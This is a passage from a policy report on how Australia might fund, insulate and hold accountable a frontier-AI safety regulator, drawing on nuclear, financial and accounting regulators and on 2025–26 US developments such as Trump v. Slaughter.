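The simplest remedy is to rely less on the levy. If taxpayers paid half the budget, the largest developer's share would fall to A$7 million. The law could also set a minimum charge for every covered developer and divide only the remainder in proportion to sales. APRA's levies already have minimum and maximum amounts. The table shows the effect of a minimum charge of A$3 million.

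| Arrangement | Largest developer pays | Share of budget lost if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Levy pays 80%, divided by sales | A$11.2 million | 32% |
| Levy pays 80%, with a A$3 million minimum each | A$8.2 million | 23% |
| Levy pays 50%, divided by sales | A$7.0 million | 20% |
| Levy pays 50%, with a A$3 million minimum each | A$4.0 million | 11% |

A minimum charge also covers developers that give their models away and have no Australian sales to measure, if the agency can make them pay. But it shifts the cost onto smaller companies. A developer with 5% of sales would pay A$1.4 million under the first arrangement and A$3.65 million under the second. Even A$3 million would be a heavy charge for Wattle's developer, which has revenue of US$60 million, so the law would need a lower minimum for companies of that size.

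A reserve gives the agency time to adjust. Adding 10% to the levy would raise an extra A$2.8 million a year, so the agency would need four years to save A$11.2 million, enough to replace the largest developer's payments for one year. The government could instead provide the full amount at the start. Parliament would have to explicitly authorise the agency to build up and spend this money, because cost recovery normally ties charges to expected costs. A special account does not create a reserve by itself. ARPANSA, for example, expects to end 2026–27 with A$787,000 in its account, enough for about eight days of payments, although it also has unspent money from earlier appropriations.

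The agency should also collect the levy in advance. If developers paid each July for the coming year, one that left in October would already have paid through the following June. The agency would not have to seek payment from a company in San Francisco that no longer had any reason to pay.

Parliament could write several years of the taxpayers' share of funding into the founding Act. Australia pays pensions under laws that do not need a new vote each year. A later parliament could repeal the funding, but ministers would have to propose that openly and win a vote in both houses, which is harder than leaving an item out of the next budget. A five-year term would give the agency time to recruit specialists while still letting Parliament correct a bad estimate reasonably soon, since nobody yet knows how much testing the models of 2031 will need.

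The same Act could require the government to cover any shortfall in the levy for 12 months after a developer leaves. Ministers sometimes help a regulator that is short of money without being required to, as the pesticides regulator's extra A$8.7 million shows. But an AI agency in a dispute with a powerful company should not have to ask ministers for money, because they might want the dispute to end.

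## Independence from ministers and from industry

An agency is independent of ministers to the extent that the law stops them from replacing its head, telling the head what to do, taking away its staff and money, or moving its work to a department they control. Suppose the 80-person agency orders the country's largest developer to delay a release by eight weeks, and the developer's chief executive calls the minister. If the law allows it, a minister who wants the order withdrawn might do any of these things, such as cutting the staff and money the agency needs to defend the order in court.

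### The legal parts of independence

The power to dismiss the agency's head matters most, because a head who can lose her job at any time may withdraw an order ministers oppose before they ask her to. The usual protection is a fixed term of about five years, which ministers can end early only for reasons listed in the statute, such as misconduct. This protection weakens towards the end of the term if the head hopes to be reappointed. A non-renewable term of seven years would avoid that problem, but a bad appointment would last longer.

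Such protections seem to work. *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2013) compared regulators in several countries and found that those with more legal independence generally had more independence in practice, measured by whether their heads tended to leave soon after a change of government.

Ministers have a better claim to direct regulators than to dismiss them, since voters can remove a minister but not a regulator. A statute can let the minister set general priorities, such as putting biological risks first, but forbid intervention in decisions about a particular company. It can also require every direction to be in writing, which would make oral directions unlawful.

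Even an agency with a well-protected head can depend on a department for its staff. The Australian AISI's staff are employees of the industry department, whose senior officials can move them to other work. A separate agency hires its own staff, although ministers can still cut its budget.

The choice of ministry matters because the minister responsible for an agency usually proposes its budget and helps choose its head. A minister who also has to attract data centres will hear from AI developers far more often than from anyone worried about their models.

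### The nuclear separation rule

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty adopted in 1994, requires "effective separation" between a country's nuclear regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The IAEA's safety standards also require governments to make the regulator effectively independent in its safety decisions.

Neither text specifies which ministry should house the regulator or who should appoint its head, and this vagueness has had consequences. Japan had already joined the treaty when it put its regulator, NISA, inside the economy ministry. In 2007, four years before the Fukushima accident, an IAEA review team judged NISA effectively independent and suggested only that the law could make this clearer.

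ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety agency, easily meets the rule because it comes under the health minister, while the organisation that runs Sydney's research reactor comes under the science minister. The health minister can give ARPANSA's chief executive directions in the public interest, but must do so in writing and inform Parliament.

The Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator is a harder case, but it is useful for AI because the government built it from nothing. Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and build more with Britain. In 2023 the government announced a regulator to license the work. Parliament passed the law in 2024, and the regulator opened in November 2025, about two and a half years after the announcement.

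The naval regulator is part of the Defence portfolio. The defence minister appoints its head and is also responsible for delivering the submarines. While the bill was before Parliament, critics including the Greens objected that this put the regulator and the promoter under one minister. The arrangement does not breach the treaty, which covers only civil power plants on land, but the same worry applies, because a submarine that is years late will embarrass the minister and a safety inspector could delay it further.

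The government replied that the naval regulator would be separate from the Department of Defence and outside the military chain of command. Although its minister is a more awkward choice than ARPANSA's, the law protects it better from ministerial direction, because the minister can give it directions only in an emergency that affects national security.

| Body | Who chooses the head | Who can direct it | Where it sits |
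|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANSA | The Governor-General, on ministers' advice | The health minister, in writing and in the public interest | Health portfolio |
| Australian naval nuclear regulator | The defence minister | The defence minister, in national security emergencies | Defence portfolio |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The President chooses the chairman from commissioners whom the Senate has confirmed | Since 2025, the White House reviews its rules | Outside any department |
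| FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body | Its own board | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can change its rules | Outside government |

Australia's partners separate the regulator less from the organisation it regulates. Britain's naval nuclear regulator is inside the Ministry of Defence. In the United States, one office, Naval Reactors, both develops the Navy's reactors and regulates their safety, and the Navy has run them since the 1950s without a reactor accident. Its director has unusual job security, with an eight-year term, and is personally accountable for any accident. An AI regulator could give its director a similarly long term, but copying the rest of the arrangement would be rash because AI developers, unlike the Navy, have competitors trying to launch first.

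### How the NRC lost independence

Until 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to take over regulation. The President could remove its five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

President Trump reduced this independence in 2025 without changing the statute. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* describes a February order that gave the White House budget office oversight of the NRC's rules. Later orders required the NRC to speed up licensing and to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation exposure limits. In June, Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause.

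Some of this is defensible. The NRC had a reputation for slowness, and Congress told it in 2024 to work more efficiently. A deadline also leaves the safety standard unchanged, at least on paper. The consultation on radiation limits is more worrying, because the Energy Department promotes nuclear power and Congress created the NRC to separate safety regulation from promotion. The AI Now Institute adds that both departments lack relevant experience with exposure limits and have reasons to speed up AI, which needs a lot of electricity.

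### Trump v. Slaughter

Hanson's dismissal looked unlawful when it happened, but much less so a year later. In March 2025 Trump had also fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove her only for the same three causes as Hanson, and she sued.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for the President. They reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to him, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The majority considered the Federal Trade Commission's powers plainly executive, since it makes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had supported independent commissions.

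An AI regulator with real powers would do all the same things. The campaign group ControlAI had proposed exactly the kind of body that the decision undermines, with commissioners on staggered terms, divided almost equally between the two parties. Staggering matters because it slows a president down. With five seats and seven-year terms, as at the FTC, a president who waited for terms to expire could expect to fill

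5 × 4/7 ≈ 3 seats in four years,

so he would control a majority only near the end of his term. If he can dismiss commissioners at will, he can empty the seats on his first day.

On the day of that decision, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's distinct history, and it is hard to see how a new AI agency could claim a similar one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress could still require a quorum, so that a president who fired too many commissioners would leave the agency unable to act. It could also require a supermajority for important decisions, which would give the minority party's members a veto.

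These measures would suit some other agencies better than an AI regulator. They prevent misuse of an agency by making it harder for the agency to act, and an agency without a quorum could not stop a dangerous model. A developer that expected an unwelcome order would benefit from vacant seats.

The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* reasonably argued that someone voters can remove should answer for decisions this large, and doubted that independent commissions had ever produced neutral government by experts. But the events of 2026 show the danger of presidential control. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) recalls that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused certain contract terms, and that a federal court then blocked him. The export controls on Anthropic's models followed in June.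 A president who can use safety powers to reward and punish companies may be too soft on a developer he favours as well as too hard on one he dislikes.

A body with no power to compel can lose its independence even more easily. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked staff of the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office, a request that required no new law or court case.

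*Slaughter* does not bind other countries. Australia's Parliament can still give the head of an agency a fixed term and limit the grounds for dismissal, as it has done many times, so the case is a much stronger argument against an independent AI agency in the United States than in Australia.

### What Congress has proposed

American legislators have several plans for AI oversight, but by mid-September 2026 none had enough support to pass. The most powerful sponsor is John Thune, the Senate majority leader, who has been drafting a bill with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models,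 subject to appeal in a federal court. The senators were still arguing over how much power the government should have and had not published a text.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further and pause AI development until a new cabinet agency is in place. House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium, saying America would lose its lead to China.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes three other bipartisan bills:

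- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large developers publish safety frameworks, put the Commerce Department in charge and override state laws on AI development for three years.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

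Trump has called the issue a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reports that Thune thinks Trump is "not really dug in". However, any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. And since *Slaughter*, the President could almost certainly dismiss the official who used any of these powers.

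### How an industry captures its regulator

An agency that is independent of ministers can still be captured by the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its benefit. Stigler's evidence included truck weight limits in the 1930s, which American states tended to make stricter where trucks were a greater threat to railways.

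His explanation was that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. Suppose an AI safety rule would cost five developers A$20 million each, and is worth A$10 to each of 28 million Australians. The country would gain

28 million × A$10 − 5 × A$20 million = A$180 million.

But each developer would find it worth spending millions to defeat the rule, while hardly any citizen would give up an afternoon to save A$10.

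Stigler also expected companies to welcome rules that kept competitors out. A licence that costs A$20 million to obtain is a minor burden for a giant developer but could put a small one out of business. A captured AI agency might therefore be too lenient with the largest developers and too strict with everyone else, and a study that looked only for leniency would miss the excessive strictness.

Lobbying is the most visible route to capture, but officials may also go easy on a company that might hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later employed them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the SEC, which polices American financial markets, had mostly been tougher in their cases if they later joined private law firms, perhaps to show off their skill. An AI tester could likewise impress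 a future employer by finding a flaw that nobody else had found, which is another argument for keeping bans on changing jobs short.

Honest officials can also be captured without lobbying or job offers if they depend on the industry for their facts, as Japan's nuclear regulators did before Fukushima. The legal scholar James Kwak described a related process, "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the outlook of people they admire and see often. Cultural capture is probably the most serious form for an AI agency, because many of its staff will have worked for developers and still have friends there.

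People accuse regulators of capture far more often than they prove it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that an accuser should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and caused the shift.

If an AI agency drops a required test after developers complain, it may have been captured, or the developers may have been right that the test was useless. In offshore oil, the presidential commission could trace how companies' objections had blocked a rule on accident data that the regulator itself wanted. But experts disagree about how large AI's risks are, so it will often be hard even to say what the public interest required.

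Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefits of regulation. The distinction matters when critics cite the risk of capture as a reason to have no regulator, because a weakly captured agency that still made developers secure their test environments could be well worth having.

### A FINRA for AI

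On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a regulator that industry would largely pay for, modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory organisation. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he describes a standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. It could also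 coordinate a slowdown in development.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, in which the new regulator would report to the SEC. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who seldom agree, both praised Hassabis's proposal. Officials later circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The administration has instead announced the White House Accord, under which companies hire their own auditors.

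Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, makes the best case for an industry self-regulatory body. Such a body can pay a good AI engineer about US$1 million a year and write rules faster than a government department. Congress could in principle let an ordinary agency do both, but Thomas argues that it never has, whereas it has repeatedly set up self-regulatory organisations, including for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Since *Slaughter*, a private non-profit body has the further advantage that the President can't fire its board.

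Thomas proposes several ways to keep industry from controlling the rule-making body. Independent governors would outnumber those from industry by two or three, and each new governor would need the support of both groups. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the government supervisor could write one itself. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so that no developer could threaten to stop paying.

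These protections are sensible but weaker than they look. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, so the industry governors need to persuade only two public governors to win a vote. Google is both a developer and one of the largest sellers of computing power, so it would pay a large part of Thomas's charge. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and depends heavily on few of them, while an AI body might have five members, any of which could cripple it by refusing to cooperate.

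The President would also have some control over the body. He could dismiss Thomas's supervisor, who would approve the rules and the budget and could veto new governors. Some of this control is unavoidable, because American courts limit how much government power a private body can use on its own. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The arrangement would still offer some protection, because a hostile president would have to work through several more people than he would at an ordinary agency.

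### The credit-rating objection

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge the safety of the mortgage investments the banks were selling. An agency that gave low ratings could lose the business to a rival, and many investments with top ratings turned out to be nearly worthless. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

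The analogy fits private auditors that compete for clients better than a single body with compulsory membership, because a developer that disliked the single body's results could not take its model elsewhere. Developers could still gain influence more slowly over the body's budget, board and choice of tests. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even a board with a public majority can gradually come to favour the industry as its public members acquire conflicts of interest.

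They would therefore divide the work into three parts, each funded differently. A neutral body that takes no industry money would write the specifications defining "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations, for example RAND, which has long experience of classified research, together with a civil liberties group. Developers would also have to commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

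This plan is better than Hassabis's on the most important point, which is who defines "safe", because whoever writes that definition can decide the result before any testing begins. It is also harder to build. Governments can cut the neutral funding, and much of the private philanthropy in AI safety comes from people who have invested in developers. Three sets of institutions would also have to agree on tests that change every few months. A mid-sized country could get much of the benefit more simply by having a regulator use tax money to write the specifications and charge developers for the tools.

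A FINRA-style body would be an odd fit for Australia. Thomas would bind foreign developers to the rules but give them no votes, on the grounds that a country should not let foreign firms write its laws. Every major frontier developer is foreign to Australia, so on that principle an Australian body would have no voting members from the industry.

### A standards board on the accounting model

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, accepts that the President controls agencies and tries to work around it. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that developers already have internal review committees, safety frameworks and outside testers, but lack a written standard for what these must achieve and independent auditors to confirm that each developer has met it.

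Accounting offers a precedent for making a standard-setter independent of industry. In 1973 the accounting profession set up an international committee to write standards. For 25 years its members worked part-time and kept their ties to accounting firms, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules until it changed. In 2001 the members became full-time, gave up those ties and began to draw salaries from a foundation that they did not control. In 2009 securities regulators gained a veto over appointments, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

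The precedent is attractive because an industry club became fairly independent, but the club changed because a government regulator held something it wanted. American accounting still depends on such a regulator. The United States uses standards from its own private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board. NTIA's *Financial assurance* explains that companies must follow them because a statute lets the SEC recognise a suitable body's standards as "generally accepted". The SEC's commissioners, whom the President can replace, could withdraw that recognition.

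Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that the Trump administration gave the government board that oversees American auditors new leadership in February. So the accounting model keeps standard-setting at some distance from the White House, but not the work of checking that auditors apply the standards properly. Congress would have to pass a law like the one for accounting to make an AI standard binding.

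Private standard-setters can also give way to political pressure. In October 2008, as banks were failing, the European Commission threatened to change the international accounting rules on its own. The standards board skipped its usual public consultation and quickly let banks move some assets into categories where they did not have to report falling market prices. An AI standards board could expect similar pressure the first time its standard kept an important model off the market.

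A simpler obstacle is that AI has no accepted measure of safety, whereas accountants knew how to count money long before they had an international board. An early AI standard would therefore mostly describe procedures, such as which tests to run and who must see the results. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* accepts that private bodies should only measure, and that elected governments must decide how safe is safe enough and when to stop a model.

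Outside the United States, the accounting model is more useful as a source of standards than as a replacement for a regulator. Australia has based its accounting rules on the international standards since 2005, and ASIC enforces them under Australian law. Australia could adopt a good international AI standard in the same way, which would save its AI safety agency a lot of drafting. Parliament would still have to decide who could penalise a developer that failed to meet the standard, and how hard it should be for a minister to dismiss that person.

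## Accountability: publication, appeal and review

An agency head whom ministers cannot easily dismiss can still make bad decisions, and somebody has to be able to identify those decisions. Suppose the 80-person agency orders an eight-week delay to a release because its staff misread their own test results. The minister should not be able to cancel the order, but the developer needs a way to challenge it, and Parliament needs to know whether such mistakes are common. Australia already has seven tools for checking regulators without letting ministers decide individual cases.

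| Tool | Problems it can reveal | Problems it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published decisions and reasons | Weak reasoning, and different treatment of similar companies | Cases the agency never took up |
| Ministerial statement of expectations | Priorities that differ from the government's | Mistakes in single cases |
| Parliamentary hearing | Scandals, delays and evasive answers | Technical mistakes |
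| Audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) | Missed deadlines, poor records and wasted money | Whether a technical judgement was right |
| Appeal to a tribunal or court | Unlawful or excessive orders | Lenient decisions |
| Scheduled statutory review | Poor planning and missing skills | Mistakes in single cases |
| Peer review by foreign regulators | Gaps that other countries have filled | What companies hide from the agency |

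### Reasons, hearings and audits

Publishing the reasons for decisions takes the agency little effort and makes the other accountability tools work better. If the agency holds back one developer's model because of weak safeguards but lets a rival's similar model through, outsiders can notice the difference only if both decisions are public.

Companies' announcements are a poor substitute for publication by the regulator. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters refusing to approve drugs with the companies' press releases. The press releases included only 93 of the 687 points in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one company mentioned this. The FDA began publishing large batches of these letters in 2025.

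A statement of expectations is a public letter in which a minister sets out the government's priorities for an agency. The agency replies with a statement of intent. Ministers can use the letter to ask for faster decisions or more work on biological risks without intervening in any company's case. But even a general letter can affect enforcement, as ASIC's retreat from its litigation slogan in 2021 suggests.

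Australian senators can question agency heads several times a year, and Senate committees can hold longer inquiries. A committee can embarrass an agency and its minister, but it can't make either of them act. The Senate inquiry into ASIC lasted 20 months and received 198 submissions, according to The Conversation. The Senate Economics References Committee's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission investigation and enforcement* (2024), which ended the inquiry in July 2024, concluded that ASIC had "comprehensively failed to fulfil its regulatory remit". The Senate expects governments to respond to such reports within three months, but the Australian Government's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission report* (2026) took almost 26 months.

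Auditors at the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) can read an agency's files and compare them with what the law requires. In June 2020 they reported on how the environment department approved large projects. Of the approvals they examined, 79% had conditions that contained errors or departed from the department's procedures. In 2018–19 the department missed its legal deadlines by an average of 116 days. Auditors could check whether an AI agency had repeated tests as promised, but they would need outside experts to judge whether the tests were any good.

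### Appeals

Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal can reconsider many government decisions from the beginning and replace them with its own, while the Federal Court decides only whether an agency acted lawfully. If an agency misread a developer's test results, the developer would usually do better in the tribunal, because the agency's decision could be lawful despite the scientific mistake.

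Ordinary appeals are too slow for frontier AI, because a model can lose much of its value during one. The statute could give the tribunal 30 days to decide appeals against orders that delay a release, and let it appoint an independent expert to examine the tests. An order should stay in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it, so that a developer can't release a dangerous model simply by appealing.

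Appeals also push agencies towards leniency. A developer will challenge an order that costs it money, but nobody with a similar stake will challenge a decision to approve a model. Australia's federal environment law partly corrects this by letting conservation groups challenge approvals in court even when they have no financial interest. An AI statute could give the same right to research groups and to the owners of computers that a model had broken into. Some of them would bring weak cases, so it would be sensible to let them ask the court only to return a decision to the agency for reconsideration.

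### The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority

On the Hayne royal commission's advice, Parliament created the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA) to review ASIC and APRA. It had three part-time members and a secretariat of Treasury staff. The law bars it from reviewing individual cases, so neither a bank nor a minister can use it to reopen a decision.

The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority's *Effectiveness and Capability Review of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2022) found ASIC "generally effective and capable" in planning, surveillance and licensing. It recommended better technology, better relations with the companies and people ASIC deals with, a wider mix of skills and better measurement of results. It left enforcement, Hayne's main concern, for a later review. The Senate committee did examine enforcement and was much more critical two years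 later. Both assessments may be right about the parts of ASIC they covered, but a minister could quote only the one that supported their position.

The FRAA's 2023 review of how APRA regulates pension funds was more useful. The review found everyday supervision sound but preparations for dealing with a failing fund "significantly less developed", according to Insurance News' *APRA told to lift game on superannuation resolution*. No company would have appealed over that weakness, and a parliamentary committee would probably have noticed it only after a large fund collapsed.

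In November 2025, Parliament lengthened the interval between these reviews from two years to five and allowed the FRAA to have no members between them. In its response to a Senate report, the Australian Government (2026) argued that longer intervals would allow more thorough reviews and give the regulators time to act on the findings. Cost was also a factor, since the 2023 budget papers counted the change as a partial offset for other spending, according to the financial advisers' news site ifa.

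In 2022 the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA) planned to review ASIC again in 2023–24. By the time it reviewed APRA, the start had slipped to 2026, according to MinterEllison's *'Helpful guidance and reinforcement' of APRA's existing priorities*. The FRAA now has until 30 June 2028, and the government must appoint a new panel before it can begin. ASIC could therefore go almost six years between reviews.

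Frontier AI changes fast, so an AI agency needs a review at least every two years. Its founding Act should set the dates, require each review to cover enforcement, and let a parliamentary committee appoint the reviewers if the minister does not.

### Review by foreign regulators

In November 2018 an IAEA team spent 12 days examining how Australia regulates radiation and made 23 recommendations and 12 weaker suggestions. A follow-up team of seven experts from six countries visited in October 2023. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Mission to Australia* (2023) closed 16 of the recommendations and 10 of the suggestions.

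Three of the seven recommendations still open address problems that would matter just as much for AI. Regulators were short of trained staff, the states applied national safety codes unevenly, and no regulator had a structured way to use incident reports to improve the rules. In January 2023, for example, a radioactive source went missing from a damaged gauge in transit through Western Australia. Searchers recovered it, and the state's regulator told owners to stop using that type of gauge. By October the other states had done little in response.

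Australia's national radiation agency, ARPANSA (2024), reported that it had met every recommendation addressed to it. Most of the remaining work belonged to the federal and state governments, so an audit of ARPANSA alone might have missed it. The IAEA team had also questioned how ARPANSA checks the facilities it runs itself. ARPANSA now brings in a state or territory official for those checks.

The number of closed recommendations is a poor way to rank countries. Britain's 2024 follow-up, *Nuclear and radiological safety*, closed 19 of 24 recommendations, a slightly higher share than Australia's, but the IAEA warns against such comparisons.

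Foreign reviewers come by invitation and see mostly what their hosts show them. An IAEA team judged Japan's nuclear regulator effectively independent four years before the Fukushima accident. Reviewers of an AI agency would also lack anything like the IAEA's detailed safety standards. To compensate, staff from the EU AI Office and the UK AISI, who deal with the same developers, could check the agency's work directly by repeating a few of its tests and reading the files on its hardest decisions.

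### What to publish and what to withhold

Much of the agency's accountability depends on publication, but a full test report could be dangerous. If it listed the steps in making a pathogen that a model could help with, a terrorist would know which model to use and what to ask. Developers also have real trade secrets, such as their training methods, but they may call anything embarrassing a trade secret, and officials may classify records of their own mistakes.

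Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing findings into three tiers: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of what a model can do. They want the tiers defined before the first finding is classified, because officials tend to classify more and more without defined limits. The table applies a version of their rule to the hypothetical release that an agency delayed from June to August.

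| Tier | Who sees it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone, within days | The agency delayed the model because its biological safeguards failed a test |
| Confidential | The developer, and any other developer with the same weakness | The wording that got past the safeguards |
| Classified | Officials and a few developer staff with security clearances | The steps in making a pathogen that the model explained well |

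The public tier should also contain the agency's rules, the list of developers it covers, every order and fine with reasons, and a record of meetings with developers. The agency should withhold secret test questions, unfixed security flaws and the names of whistleblowers. A developer that claims a trade secret should have to mark the exact passage and explain how a competitor could use it.

Secrecy also needs a time limit and an outside check. The agency could, for instance, publish details of a security flaw 90 days after the developer fixed it, unless other models had the same flaw. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security already examines the secret work of the country's intelligence agencies. An official with similar access could read a sample of the AI agency's withheld decisions each year and report how many the agency should have published.

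### The unpublished American framework

The US government has kept even the text of its voluntary framework for reviewing AI models secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August 2026 and sued on 1 September. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials are choosing, without outside oversight, which companies can release products and which customers can use them.

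The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's letter of 30 October, reported in November, covered 30 records totalling 60 pages. Officials withheld every page and said they could not separate out any part for release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

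Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Twenty-eight of the records, mostly emails, named "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The government said the names came from developers' confidential customer lists. Another record was a draft executive order that discussed legal authority. Governments normally keep their lawyers' advice private, though they should still be able to name the law they rely on.

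The last record was the seven-page framework itself, which officials withheld partly on national security grounds. Under a tiered rule, they could have blacked out any details of the tests and published the rest, such as which models the framework covers, how long a review may last and how a company can object. Without the framework, a developer that officials ask to wait can't tell whether the rules require the wait or the officials simply dislike the company. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons. Australia, by comparison, published its rapid review of the Medicare breach.

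### The case that the NRC is too slow

An agency can do harm by refusing or delaying things that are safe, although accountability usually means catching one that was too lenient. Critics most often cite the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, as an example. According to President Trump's May 2025 order on reforming the NRC, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete, but only two of those authorised since then had entered commercial operation.

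The NRC is also expensive. It charges applicants about US$300 for each hour of its staff's time, so a slow review costs them more. Operators also pay over US$5 million a year for each operating reactor. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than US$500 million preparing the application it submitted at the end of 2016. The NRC certified the design six years later, in January 2023.

Delay can cost lives as well as money. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so if it would have replaced coal, a one-year delay costs about

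8 × 25 = 200 lives.

The figure would be lower for a reactor that replaced gas or a modern, well-filtered coal plant, but few reactor accidents have killed that many people.

The NRC is responsible for only part of the shortage of reactors. Hardly any company applied to build one between 1978 and 2007, because demand for electricity grew slowly and construction costs rose sharply. Since 2012 the NRC has issued combined licences for 14 reactors, but companies have finished only two of them, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The licence review for those two took about four years, and the first then took another eleven to enter service. Critics can fairly argue that the NRC's rules also slow construction and raise its cost, but that effect is harder to measure.

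Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. It cut the hourly fee for developers of advanced reactors by more than half and set a 25-month limit for some applications to build at existing nuclear sites. It also told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Trump, who was also taking more control of the commission, went further in a May 2025 order that called for a decision within 18 months on any new reactor and within 12 months on keeping an old one running.

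The NRC could evidently work faster. Its staff took about a year and a half to complete the safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, finishing in December 2025, well ahead of the original schedule. If they missed anything, it may not become clear until the plant runs.

Deadlines can weaken a safety review because staff who run out of time must either refuse an application they have not finished checking or approve it anyway. Approval is easier when the government wants more reactors. A disputed study by Carpenter suggests that drug reviewers made more mistakes just before their deadlines. The proposed staff cuts make such mistakes more likely at the NRC. Stephen Saunders argues in Fierce Network that a regulator with too few engineers loses the capacity to say no, and he points out that the NRC must oversee 94 reactors while it licenses a new generation of designs.

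An AI agency should have deadlines for its reviews and enough staff to meet them. It could be allowed to extend a review once, for a fixed period, if it published its reasons. This would give officials more time when a test produced an alarming result in the last week, and outsiders could count how often they used the extension.

### Measuring failure in both directions

The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority found no settled way to measure how well a regulator works. ASIC reports how many licences it grants, how long they take, how many investigations it completes and how much it collects in penalties. These figures don't measure whether it licensed the right people or deterred misconduct. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority uses far more measures, about 90, too many for most members of parliament to follow.

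An AI agency could publish five.

| Measure | Possible sign of leniency | Possible sign of excessive caution |
|---|---|---|
| Time from filing to decision | Nearly every model passes within days | Many reviews run past the deadline |
| Share of incidents that outsiders found first | High | None |
| Share of orders obeyed on time | Low | None |
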